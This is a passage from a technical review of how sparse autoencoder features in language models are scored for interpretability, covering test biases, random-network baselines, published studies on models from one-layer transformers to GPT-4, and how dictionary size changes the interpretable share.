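The score also depends on context as much as on meaning. A feature that fires for boats and gulls would score well because both appear by the sea, while a monosemantic feature for red might score badly because red things have little else in common. Filus and Pokuciński tested the score only on image models and models that combine images with text, so it is too early to rely on it for language models. In their tests, it mostly agreed with an older score that uses a separate model to compare the activating images, but the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.93 depending on the SAE.

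### How a second meaning goes unnoticed

Suppose that 5% of a feature's firings have a second, unrelated meaning. If a researcher looks at 20 firings chosen at random, the chance that none of them shows the second meaning is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If a feature's second meaning makes up 5% of its firings, a researcher who reads 20 random examples has a 74% chance of seeing that meaning at most once, and a single odd example is easy to dismiss as noise. It takes 59 examples to bring the chance of missing it completely below 5%, or 299 if the second meaning makes up only 1% of firings. SAEBench's test uses four activating passages. Even if all four were random, a second meaning that makes up 5% of firings would be absent 81% of the time, and two of the four are among the strongest activations rather than random.

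Looking only at a feature's strongest activations can hide one of its meanings, because the two meanings may activate it at different strengths. Suppose French activates the feature at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 10, and dogs between 0 and 5. Even if dogs account for half of all firings, the strongest quarter contains no dogs, so looking at the top 200 examples instead of the top 20 wouldn't help.

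The choice of examples affects the descriptions as well as the tests. EleutherAI found that descriptions written from a feature's strongest examples were too narrow and predicted weaker firings less well than descriptions written from a sample of all firings. SAEBench shows the describing model 15 passages, 10 of which are those where the feature fires most strongly.

Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that testing on purely random text has the opposite problem. Their example is a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. If those mentions are scattered through the text, there is a 94% chance that 20 random passages of 32 tokens contain none. The description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, as does any other description that leads the judge to answer no every time.

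Even when the second meaning appears in the test, it lowers the score only slightly. The table shows the expected scores for a feature with two clear meanings, assuming a flawless judge and, for tests that use a description, a description that mentions only the main meaning.

| Test | Chance | Second meaning is 5% of firings | Second meaning is 50% of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, feature active on 1% of tokens | 0 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
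| Detection or fuzzing, balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Finding the odd passage out of five | 20% | 91% | 75% |

The calculation for simulation assumes that every firing is equally strong, so an evenly split feature scores 0.71. Only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons reached 0.7. In detection, the judge misses half of the activating passages and makes no other mistakes, so the feature scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

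The odd-one-out score is high because the judge can often find the intruder by grouping the passages. If two passages are in French and two are about dogs, the fifth is the intruder. Only a three-to-one split leaves two candidates, and the calculation assumes that the judge then guesses between them.

Real judges also make mistakes on monosemantic features, so a score of 0.75 could come from a monosemantic or a polysemantic feature. As with neurons, a polysemantic feature would not be penalized at all if its description named both meanings.

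### From a score to a share

Turning scores into an interpretable share takes three more choices:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,[s_i \ge t]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of feature i, t is the threshold, and the bracket is 1 if the feature passes and 0 otherwise. The researcher also chooses which features to include in the sums and the weight $w_i$ of each.

The threshold matters a lot for real scores too. In Paulo and Belrose's human test, the average score was 65%, with a third of the features above 80% and one in seven below 30%. For the same features and judges, the interpretable share is therefore about 33% with a threshold of 80% and about 86% with a threshold of 30%, and neither share can be calculated from the average alone.

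Noise in the scores also affects the share of features that count as interpretable. If every feature has a true score of 0.65, the threshold is 0.7, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, 31% of the features pass by luck. Testing each feature on four times as many passages halves the error and lowers the share to 16%, although the features and their average score are the same.

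Scores for individual features can be very noisy. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features several times with different random draws of activating passages, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured what fraction of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. This fraction was about zero for simulation scores in both models, and for detection scores it was 18% in Pythia and 7% in Apertus. The choice of draw, text collection, describing model and wording together accounted for more variation than the type of SAE did. Average scores were steadier, especially for detection, where Pythia's averages stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Small differences in interpretable share between two papers could therefore easily come from the test, unless both papers used the same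 procedure and enough passages per feature.

Researchers must also decide whether to count dead features, and the way they pick features for a test can make that decision without anyone noticing. To get about 250 active features for each experiment, van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 candidates for Pythia-160M but 2,000 for Apertus-8B, where a smaller share fired. If 200 of the 250 passed some test, the interpretable share would be 80% in both models, but counting every candidate would lower it to 67% for Pythia and 10% for Apertus. Their sample was only 320,000 tokens, and some of the features that never fired in it would fire in a larger one and be counted as active.

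The usual practice is to weight all features equally, which answers the question of how much of the dictionary is interpretable. Someone who wants to explain what the network does on a typical input may care more about the features it uses most. Zhang and Wang measure use by a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. If 90% of the features pass but the other 10% carry half of the activation, the share is 90% with equal weights and 50% when weighted by use. Weighting by use also settles the question of dead features, since their weight is zero. (Zhang and Wang's results for the most-used features belong with the evidence on remaining polysemanticity.)

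### Testing the tests on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether SAE features score well even when the network underneath has learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
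- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- a control that uses the trained model but gives every token a new random vector each time it appears

Most of the SAEs were TopK with 32 active features and an expansion factor of 64. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random features and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

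For Pythia-6.9B, the score curves of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Detection scores gave similar results. Heap and colleagues also varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128 for Pythia-160M, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

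In the random networks used as a control, a word still starts out as the same vector wherever it appears, and the random layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find it. The features from these networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens. One feature from an untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on "trainers", and its top examples included sports coaches, training devices and running shoes. The description "the word trainers" would predict well when the feature fires, even though the word's senses have little in common.

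In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these features still scored high. Features from random networks didn't become more varied in later layers. The control also makes it less likely that the judge relied on shortcuts in the marking like those Chen found, since they should have raised the control's score too.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They recommend random networks as a routine baseline, along with measures of how abstract the features are. They explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

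This is a convincing objection to using average scores as evidence of learned computation, but a weaker one to using them as a measure of monosemanticity, because a feature that fires only on "papers" is easy to interpret. Even if 80% of features are interpretable, most of those could be features for single words, so researchers who report the share should also give some indication of how many single-word features it includes.

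Karvonen and colleagues reported a similar comparison on Pythia-1B in a March 2025 update to SAEBench. SAEs on the trained model generally scored significantly higher than those on the random model, except on a test of whether removing the features for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts unaffected. They warn that most of their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, so comparisons between a trained and a random model need caution.

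The reply doesn't refute Heap and colleagues, because most of SAEBench's metrics measure other things, such as whether features can detect labelled concepts or help to remove a bias, and a random network is much less useful for those tasks. But the two groups do seem to disagree about automated interpretability, a SAEBench metric that Heap and colleagues also tested on Pythia-1B. They used different judges and different versions of the tests, which may be enough to explain the disagreement, since such choices affect the scores so much.

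## What share of learned features is interpretable in small and large language models?

The best-known studies of SAE features compare them with neurons, and most report a median or average score instead of the share of features that are interpretable. In one-layer models, most of the learned features that fire regularly seem to be interpretable, but the only support for a percentage is an informal remark and a sample of eight features. Anthropic's researchers found that features in Claude 3 Sonnet were easier to interpret than neurons on average. OpenAI's researchers warned that many activations of GPT-4 features don't yet fit a single meaning. These results date from 2023 and 2024, when SAEs were newer and the language models used as judges were much weaker than today's.

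### Human ratings in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues made most of their measurements on A/1, a dictionary of 4,096 features learned from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer's MLP layer. Before rating features, they removed 168 dead ones, which never fired on 100 million tokens, and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. This left 3,636 features, or 89% of the dictionary. If the removed features count as failures, the interpretable share of the rest has to be multiplied by 0.89.

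Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, then did the blind rating. He judged each unit's weaker activations too, because a second meaning can be missed by looking only at the strongest ones. The researchers divided each unit's range, from zero to its strongest activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the whole unit and rated intervals against it. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

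Part of the rating concerned the tokens that a unit promotes, meaning those it makes the language model more likely to output next. In a one-layer model, researchers can read these almost directly from the weights. The rubric had five parts:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the most strongly activating tokens fit it (0–5)
- how well the promoted tokens fit it (0–3)
- an extra point if the promoted tokens that don't fit are clearly weaker than those that do (0–1)
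- how specific the interpretation is (0–3)

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens can't earn the extra point.

The median interval of a learned feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The researchers considered features scoring above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this judgement very subjective. Full marks for confidence and for the activating tokens total exactly 8, so a feature also needs a specific meaning or sensible promoted tokens to exceed 8.

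A median of 12 means that between 50% and 100% of the feature intervals are above that cutoff. This doesn't give the share of features that pass in every interval. If 80% of intervals passed, that share could be 80%, with all the failures in the same 20% of features, or zero, with two or three failures in every feature. At least some of the failures were probably spread across features, since strong intervals fitted the interpretations better than weak ones.

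The difference can be large, as in a feature for Arabic script that the researchers studied in detail. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature. The figure is 98% for activations above a strength of 5 and only 25% for the weakest. Even 25% is about 190 times the normal rate, so the weak activations are far from random, but someone who saw only those might not call this an Arabic feature. Equal intervals of activation strength also give a handful of strong activations as much weight as thousands of weak ones, which makes any feature that mostly fires weakly look more interpretable.

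Bricken and colleagues also compared four hand-picked features with simple formulas that estimate how likely a text is to be Arabic script, DNA, Hebrew or base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits). The correlations were 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Under the 0.7 cutoff that OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL's neurons, the Hebrew and base64 features would fail, although both look monosemantic when they activate strongly. The base64 score is low mostly because the formula also matches hexadecimal strings, which have a learned feature of their own. A feature with one clear meaning can therefore fail a correlation test because the description covers more than the feature does.

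### Automated tests on the same dictionary

For a larger sample, Bricken and colleagues used a form of simulation. Claude 2 wrote each description from 49 examples, then used it to predict activations on 60 examples of nine tokens each. In 20 of these, the token that most activates the feature appeared out of its usual context, which should catch descriptions that are too broad. The learned features scored clearly higher than the neurons.

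As a random baseline, the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled network. The median feature from this SAE scored higher than the median A/1 feature.

The random network's features fell into two groups. Some fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and were trivial to describe. The others fired on an apparently arbitrary mixture of contexts and scored about as badly as the polysemantic neurons. The researchers counted a feature as single-token if its 20 examples from the top interval all had the same most active token. The trained network's features had higher automated activation scores than the random network's only when single-token features were excluded. Jermyn also rated the trained network's features higher.

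Another test checked the descriptions against the tokens that features promote. For each feature, Claude received 100 tokens, half strongly promoted and half random, and used the description to pick those that could plausibly follow when the feature fired. Its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The average and median scores for features were both 74%, so most features were probably somewhere between chance and perfectly predictable. If every feature had been either at chance or perfectly predictable, an average of 74% would mean that 48% were predictable. The median for neurons was only 53%, so at least half of them were close to chance and a minority of better ones raised the average.

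When the researchers replaced the MLP layer's activations with A/1's reconstruction, they kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. This percentage measures how much useful information the dictionary preserves, not the share of its features that are interpretable.

An informal remark in the appendix comes closer to an actual share. The researchers found that features form two clusters by how often they fire, and they report that, anecdotally, almost all features in the high-density cluster are interpretable and almost none in the ultralow-density cluster are. For A/1, this would mean a share close to 100% without the 460 removed features and close to 89% with them. The high median rating makes this believable, but nobody counted the interpretable features. The researchers also acknowledge that their features aren't completely monosemantic and that the weak activations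 may conceal some polysemanticity.

### Two replications

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) repeated the experiment on gelu-1l, an open one-layer model with 2,048 MLP neurons. His SAE had 16,384 learned features, again an expansion factor of 8. Six of the first eight features he looked at outside the ultra-low-frequency cluster seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines and text in title case, one on a connective followed by a pronoun, as in "and I", and several on particular tokens.

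Nanda points out that he didn't study this rigorously. The sample is also so small that six out of eight is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 40% to over 90%.

The cluster he set aside affects the estimate more than sampling error does. It contained about 60% of his dictionary, and its features weren't interpretable as far as he could tell. If six in eight of the other features are interpretable, the interpretable share is 75% without the cluster and 30% with it.

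His cutoff for this cluster was one firing per 10,000 tokens, 100 times higher than Bricken and colleagues' cutoff, so a good feature for a rare topic could be in the cluster. Such features probably make up little of the 60%, though, because almost all of the cluster's features had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. Removing the entire cluster lowered the proportion of the MLP layer's contribution that the SAE preserved from 92% to 91%, so more than half of the dictionary contributed almost nothing.

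Two SAEs with the same expansion factor, both trained on one-layer models, had very different numbers of useless features. Nanda suspects that the difference may come from how he restarted rarely active features. He gave them new random weights, while Bricken and colleagues pointed each dead feature towards an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. A training detail like this could easily cause a difference in the interpretable share between two models.

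Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues had less success in *Reading The Dictionary*, an undated replication. They trained their own one-layer transformer on multilingual text, and SAEs with 512 to 16,384 features. They found some clear features, such as one for Japanese legal terminology, but had trouble finding features whose promoted tokens matched their strongest activations. They guess that more than half of the features with interpretable top activations did not promote tokens that made sense.

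They didn't count these features either, and they suspect that their calculation of promoted tokens or their sampling may have been wrong. Adding the features' directions to the model's activations did produce text that fitted the promoted tokens. Still, if the guess is roughly right, fewer than half of the features whose top activations make sense also have promoted tokens that make sense. Jermyn's rubric gave the promoted tokens only 3 of its 14 points, so a feature could pass without those points.

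### Pythia-70M against four baselines

Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions, and their main comparison uses an expansion factor of 2, or 1,024 learned features. They compared the features with four other sets of directions:

- the residual stream's own coordinates
- random directions
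- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are as far as possible from a normal distribution

They scored 150 features from each set by simulation. GPT-4 described each feature from five 64-token passages, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activations on ten more passages.

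The interpretability of the SAE's features in Pythia-70M depends on the layer, so there is no single level for the whole model. On average, the features scored far higher than the baselines in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer there was little improvement. The researchers suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that late features are harder to describe because what matters about them is their effect on the output, which GPT-4 didn't see.

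ICA is the most important baseline for comparison. The residual stream's own coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, so it doesn't show much if sparse autoencoder features beat them. ICA was the best of the alternatives, even though the researchers ran it on only about 4 million activations because it converged slowly.

The paper lists scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 for the first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. The average is 0.31, and none would reach OpenAI's cutoff of 0.7. The highest-scoring feature also looks the most polysemantic, since GPT-4's description covers the number 5 and, at lower strengths, personal names and some nouns. Five features are far too few to estimate the percentage that are interpretable, but they show that a score can be well above the baselines and still be low in absolute terms.

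Cunningham and colleagues also left out rare features, skipping any that fired in fewer than 20 of 50,000 passages. That is a cutoff of about one token in 160,000 if a feature fires once per passage. In the other two studies with a known cutoff, Nanda excluded features that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000, and Bricken and colleagues excluded those that fire on fewer than one in a million.

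In MLP layers, many learned features were still easier to interpret than neurons, but many others were dead. In one dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to test. Even if all of these had passed, the interpretable share of the whole dictionary would have been below 50%.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic doesn't disclose the model's dimensions, so outsiders can't calculate the expansion factors. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, so at most 35% could be interpretable if dead features are included in the total.

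The researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons seemed much harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The researchers then repeated Bricken and colleagues' automated test on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. The features had clearly higher scores on average. Opus also rated how well activating passages matched the descriptions, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match, and the features again scored higher.

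None of these comparisons gives the share of features that pass. The paper's 82% figure is about similarity to neurons, not interpretability. The researchers compared a random subset of the 1-million-feature dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers, and for 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. This shows that the SAE found something other than individual neurons, but the features could still be polysemantic.

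The paper's most detailed evidence concerns features that the researchers chose because they were easy to interpret. Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each of four such features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, matched the feature's description. Strong activations matched very well and weak ones less well. For example, a feature for transport infrastructure also fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

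A feature for errors in code is more useful for comparing large models with small ones. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero, writing to a null pointer and adding a string to a number. These inputs share almost no words, so someone who saw only a few might reasonably call the feature polysemantic.

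The researchers tested their interpretation by changing the feature's activation. When they set it very high, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that the feature has one role in the model, and a judge who only reads activating text wouldn't have it.

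### GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million features, on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's dimensions. Few of the SAE's features were dead, so counting the dead ones would barely change an estimate of the interpretable share.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" lists as a limitation that many of the features' random activations, "especially in GPT-4, are not yet adequately monosemantic". The researchers had also studied GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, so they were comparing a large model with a small one from their own work on both. They don't say how many activations they checked or how they judged them. They thought that better techniques, larger dictionaries and more training data might fix the problem.

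The remark also concerns activations rather than features. If about 30% of a random sample of activations didn't fit their features' meanings, the errors could be spread evenly, leaving no feature perfectly clean, or they could all come from 30% of the features whose activations never fit, leaving the other 70% perfectly clean. This assumes that all features contribute equally to the sample.

For GPT-2 small, the researchers also tested features with Neuron to Graph, a method that doesn't use a language model as the judge. It takes up to 16 passages that activate a feature and finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it. It then checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced without losing the activation. The result is a set of token patterns, such as a particular word followed by any token and then a comma.

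These patterns get two scores. Precision is the share of the patterns' matches on which the feature fires, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the patterns match. One example feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its patterns were almost always right but missed nearly half of the firings. Another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. A low score doesn't prove that a feature is polysemantic, because token patterns can't express an abstract concept. The feature for errors in code would score badly for this reason. The researchers note that the method captures only very simple patterns.

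They also measured how much of GPT-4's performance is preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. On the same kind of measure that gave Bricken and colleagues 79%, the SAE preserved 98.2%. But the researchers consider that figure misleading because the measure compares the SAE with setting the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the SAE in place performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Neither figure measures how many of the SAE's features are interpretable.

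### Gemma 3 and the use of ready-made descriptions

Many researchers now use public SAEs such as Gemma Scope 2, along with the automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia, instead of training their own. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used both to study how fine-tuning changes Gemma 3 1B. The model's residual stream has 1,152 dimensions, so his three dictionaries, with 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 features, have expansion factors of about 14, 57 and 228.

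Chopra looked up the descriptions of the features that fine-tuning had disturbed most. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted these descriptions into seven groups, such as code, safety and reasoning, and gave a confidence score for each choice. The score measures how well a description fits its group, not how well it fits the feature, so the results would look just as clear if 30% of the descriptions were wrong. Studies like this one depend on a high share of features being interpretable, but they don't measure that share.

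The study also suggests that a share measured on one version of a model may not apply to another. After fine-tuning on a language-understanding task, the activation vectors at layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original ones, but the feature activations of the largest dictionary had a similarity of only 0.56. The SAE's weights hadn't changed, so either different features were firing or the same ones were firing at different strengths. Descriptions that were accurate for the original model may be less accurate for the fine-tuned one, and would be worth retesting on the new activations.

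### Do large models have a lower share?

The table lists the results from 2023 and 2024, along with the undated replication. "Share" means the fraction of features that pass a test.

| Study | Model and layer | Dictionary size | Expansion factor | Judge | Criterion | Result | Share or score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer, MLP layer | 4,096 | 8× | One author, blinded | Rubric from 0 to 14 | 12 for feature intervals, 0 for neurons | Median score |
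| Bricken and colleagues | Same | 4,096 | 8× | Claude 2 | Recognising promoted tokens (chance is 50%) | 74% for features, 58% for neurons | Mean score |
| Nanda | gelu-1l, MLP layer | 16,384 | 8× | The author | Seems interpretable | 6 of 8, or about 30% of the dictionary if the ultra-low-frequency cluster fails | Share, tiny sample |
| Ayonrinde and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 to 16,384 | Not stated | The authors | Promoted tokens make sense, given interpretable top activations | Less than half | Share, guessed |
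| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 1,024 | 2× | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Correlation of predicted and real activations | Far above baselines in early layers, level with ICA by layer 4 | Mean score |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle of the residual stream | About 1 million to 34 million | Undisclosed | Claude 3 Opus | Correlation of predicted and real activations | Above neurons | Mean score |
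| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | Undisclosed | The authors | Impression of random activations | Many not adequately monosemantic | Neither |

These rows don't support a fair comparison between a small and a large model. The closest pair is Bricken and colleagues' automated activation test and Templeton and colleagues' later version, since both come from Anthropic and use the same procedure. But Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead of Claude 2, and trained their SAEs on the residual stream instead of an MLP layer. Any higher scores for Claude 3 Sonnet's features might only show that Opus was better at writing descriptions.

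Heap and colleagues applied the same test to models of different sizes, as did van der Ben and colleagues. However, both groups were mainly evaluating the tests themselves, and comparing average scores wouldn't show how many features pass.

The definition of "interpretable" can also change the share by more than model size plausibly could, as it did for Nanda's dictionary and in Paulo and Belrose's human test. So if someone reports 80% for a small model and 50% for a large one, using different definitions, we can infer almost nothing about the models from the gap.

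One reason to expect lower scores for large models is that a larger model probably represents more concepts. A dictionary of a given size then leaves more of them out, and the learned features may have to mix concepts. Gao and colleagues' remark about GPT-4 and their hope that a larger dictionary would help both fit this explanation.

The other reasons concern the tests. The features reported for one-layer models are often easy to describe because they respond to a particular token or an obvious context, such as "the" in mathematical text. Claude 3 Sonnet has features for more abstract concepts, such as errors in code, which need a more abstract description and a judge who understands it. A weak judge would give such a feature a low score even if it had exactly one meaning. Some of the difference in scores would then come from how hard the features are to describe, and the difference in monosemanticity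 could be smaller than it appears from the scores. Stronger judges should reduce this problem.

Gemma 3 would suit a proper comparison because Gemma Scope 2 offers the same nominal dictionary sizes for every model in the family. A researcher could use one judge and one threshold throughout, report the interpretable share with and without dead features, and list single-token features separately. The sample would need to be larger than in the early studies. With 100 features per model, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, the researcher would miss a real difference between 80% and 70% more than half the time. With about 300 per model, they would detect it four times out of five.

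## Does the interpretable share rise or fall with the expansion factor?

Among features that fire, the interpretable share probably stays level or rises slightly as the dictionary grows. Among all features it often falls, because large dictionaries tend to contain more dead features, which never fire. Both statements are partly inferences, since researchers who compare dictionary sizes usually report average scores rather than the share of features that pass a test. Larger dictionaries do worse on some related tests, such as how reliably a feature fires on the text it should respond to.

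Each comparison below keeps to one model and layer at a time, so dictionary size and expansion factor rise together.

### Share and count

The number of interpretable features can grow even as their share falls. Suppose 80% of features pass some test in a dictionary of 4,096, and 60% pass in a dictionary of 32,768. The number of interpretable features has grown sixfold, from 3,277 to 19,661. The larger dictionary has 28,672 more features and 16,384 more that pass, so 57% of the added features are interpretable.

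For dictionaries of sizes $m_1$ and $m_2$ with shares $s_1$ and $s_2$, the share among the added features is

$$s_{\text{added}} = \frac{s_2 m_2 - s_1 m_1}{m_2 - m_1}$$

The number of interpretable features falls only if the interpretable share shrinks by a larger factor than the dictionary grows. If the share starts at 80% and the dictionary grows eightfold, the share would have to drop below 10%.

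"Added" is imprecise here because researchers usually train each dictionary from scratch, so the larger one doesn't contain the smaller one's features. Each interpretable feature also counts separately, even if several cover variants of one concept.

The interpretable share matters to someone who opens a random feature and wants to trust its description. For finding a feature for one particular concept, the number of interpretable features matters more, and it's fine if the rest of the dictionary is useless.

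### Dead features

Templeton and colleagues give the clearest figures on dead features by dictionary size, from their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column of the table is a hypothetical in which 90% of the live features pass some test at every size.

| Dictionary size | Dead | Live features | Interpretable share of the whole dictionary, if 90% of live features pass |
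|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 88% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million | 59% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 32% |

The dictionary grew 32-fold, while the number of live features grew 11-fold. The live share of added features also fell, from 54% of the 3.1 million added between the 1 million and 4 million dictionaries to 31% of the 29.4 million added between the 4 million and 34 million dictionaries.

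In this example, the share falls from 88% to 32% even though the live features are as interpretable as before. Anyone who reports a falling share should therefore say how much of the fall comes from dead features, because they need a different fix from features that fire on several unrelated things.

The JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* show the same effect. Only 22% of the features in the 65,536-feature dictionary fired, so its overall interpretable share is at most 22%. The 4,096-feature dictionary has a higher share if more than 35% of its firing features are interpretable, which seems very likely.

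However, a large dictionary doesn't have to contain a high fraction of dead features. Gao and colleagues kept nearly all of their 16 million features alive, and Templeton and colleagues expect that better training would reduce their own dead fractions. Some of the features counted as dead in the table may also just be rare. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, and a larger dictionary can hold more such features.

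Dead features can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues first reported that ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than other types, but after they improved the training, the ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe the early result came from a high percentage of dead features. An SAE with a nominal size of 65,536 and that many dead features may behave like a much smaller one, so it is better to compare SAEs by their number of live features.

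### Average scores at different sizes

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on their one-layer transformer at expansion factors from 1× to 256×, but the blind rating described earlier covered only one dictionary, at 8×, so it can't show how the interpretable share changes with size. They published visualisations of every feature in 90 dictionaries, which someone else could use to repeat the rating at several sizes.

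In Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues found that average simulation scores were similar across dictionary sizes. Their residual-stream results cover ratios from 0.5 to 8, or 256 to 4,096 learned features for a 512-dimensional stream. Features scored well even in dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions. They used the same judges as in their main comparison, and the same L1 penalty and 20 million activation vectors for every size.

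They reasonably conclude that if each feature is about as interpretable as before and the larger dictionary reconstructs the activations better, then the larger dictionary explains more of what the model represents. But their procedure skips rare features, so the average covers only features that fire fairly often, and the proportion left out may change with dictionary size.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that the automated interpretability score generally rose with dictionary size for all seven types of SAE they tested. They trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. For Gemma-2-2B, these sizes are expansion factors of about 1.8×, 7× and 28×. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the feature descriptions, and the researchers compared sizes by averaging the scores of all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200.

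Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give the most useful numbers in *From Atoms to Trees*. They propose a hierarchical SAE, which trains dictionaries of several sizes together and links each broad feature to narrower ones in the next dictionary. As a baseline, they separately trained ordinary JumpReLU SAEs of four sizes on 100 million activation vectors from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. They adjusted the sparsity penalty during training to bring every SAE to an L0 of about 50, and scored the SAEs with SAEBench's procedure.

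| Dictionary size | Expansion factor | L0 | Average score | Position between "always no" (0%) and perfect (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.9× | 49.4 | 0.813 | 35% |
| 4,096 | 1.8× | 49.8 | 0.829 | 40% |
| 8,192 | 3.6× | 50.3 | 0.854 | 49% |
| 16,384 | 7.1× | 50.7 | 0.861 | 51% |

The last column rescales the scores to allow for the 71% that a judge gets on SAEBench's test by always answering no. The rescaled scores start lower and rise more than the raw scores. The judge got about 2.6 of the 14 passages wrong for the smallest dictionary and 1.9 for the largest.

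The rise is probably not just noise. The scores of the hierarchical SAEs also went up at every step, from 0.807 to 0.869, and four unrelated numbers would be in increasing order only one time in 24. But the rise seems to be slowing. Quadrupling the dictionary from 2,048 to 8,192 features added 0.041, while quadrupling it from 4,096 to 16,384 added 0.032. Luo and colleagues put the typical gain from 16,000 to 64,000 features at about 2.5%.

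The last column reports average scores, which can rise even when the interpretable share falls. Suppose a feature counts as interpretable if it scores 0.8 or more. In the smallest dictionary, 80% of the features could average 0.85 and the others 0.665, which gives the reported 0.813. In the largest, 70% could average 0.95 and the others 0.653, which gives the reported 0.861. The share would then fall from 80% to 70% even though the average rises, assuming that the features in each group score close to the group's average.

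There is no particular reason to think this happened. When an average rises moderately, the simplest guess is that the whole distribution moved up a bit, and the share above most thresholds rose too. But researchers already score each feature they test, so they could easily publish the distribution at each size and remove the need to guess.

Outside text, *Med-SegLens* (2026) compares expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 for SAEs on models that outline structures in medical images. The smallest dictionaries had broader, less interpretable features, while the largest had many more dead features and split concepts too finely. The researchers preferred 16×. These results fit the pattern in language models fairly well, although we can't infer the best expansion factor for Gemma from the best one for medical scans.

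### Larger dictionaries have less sensitive features

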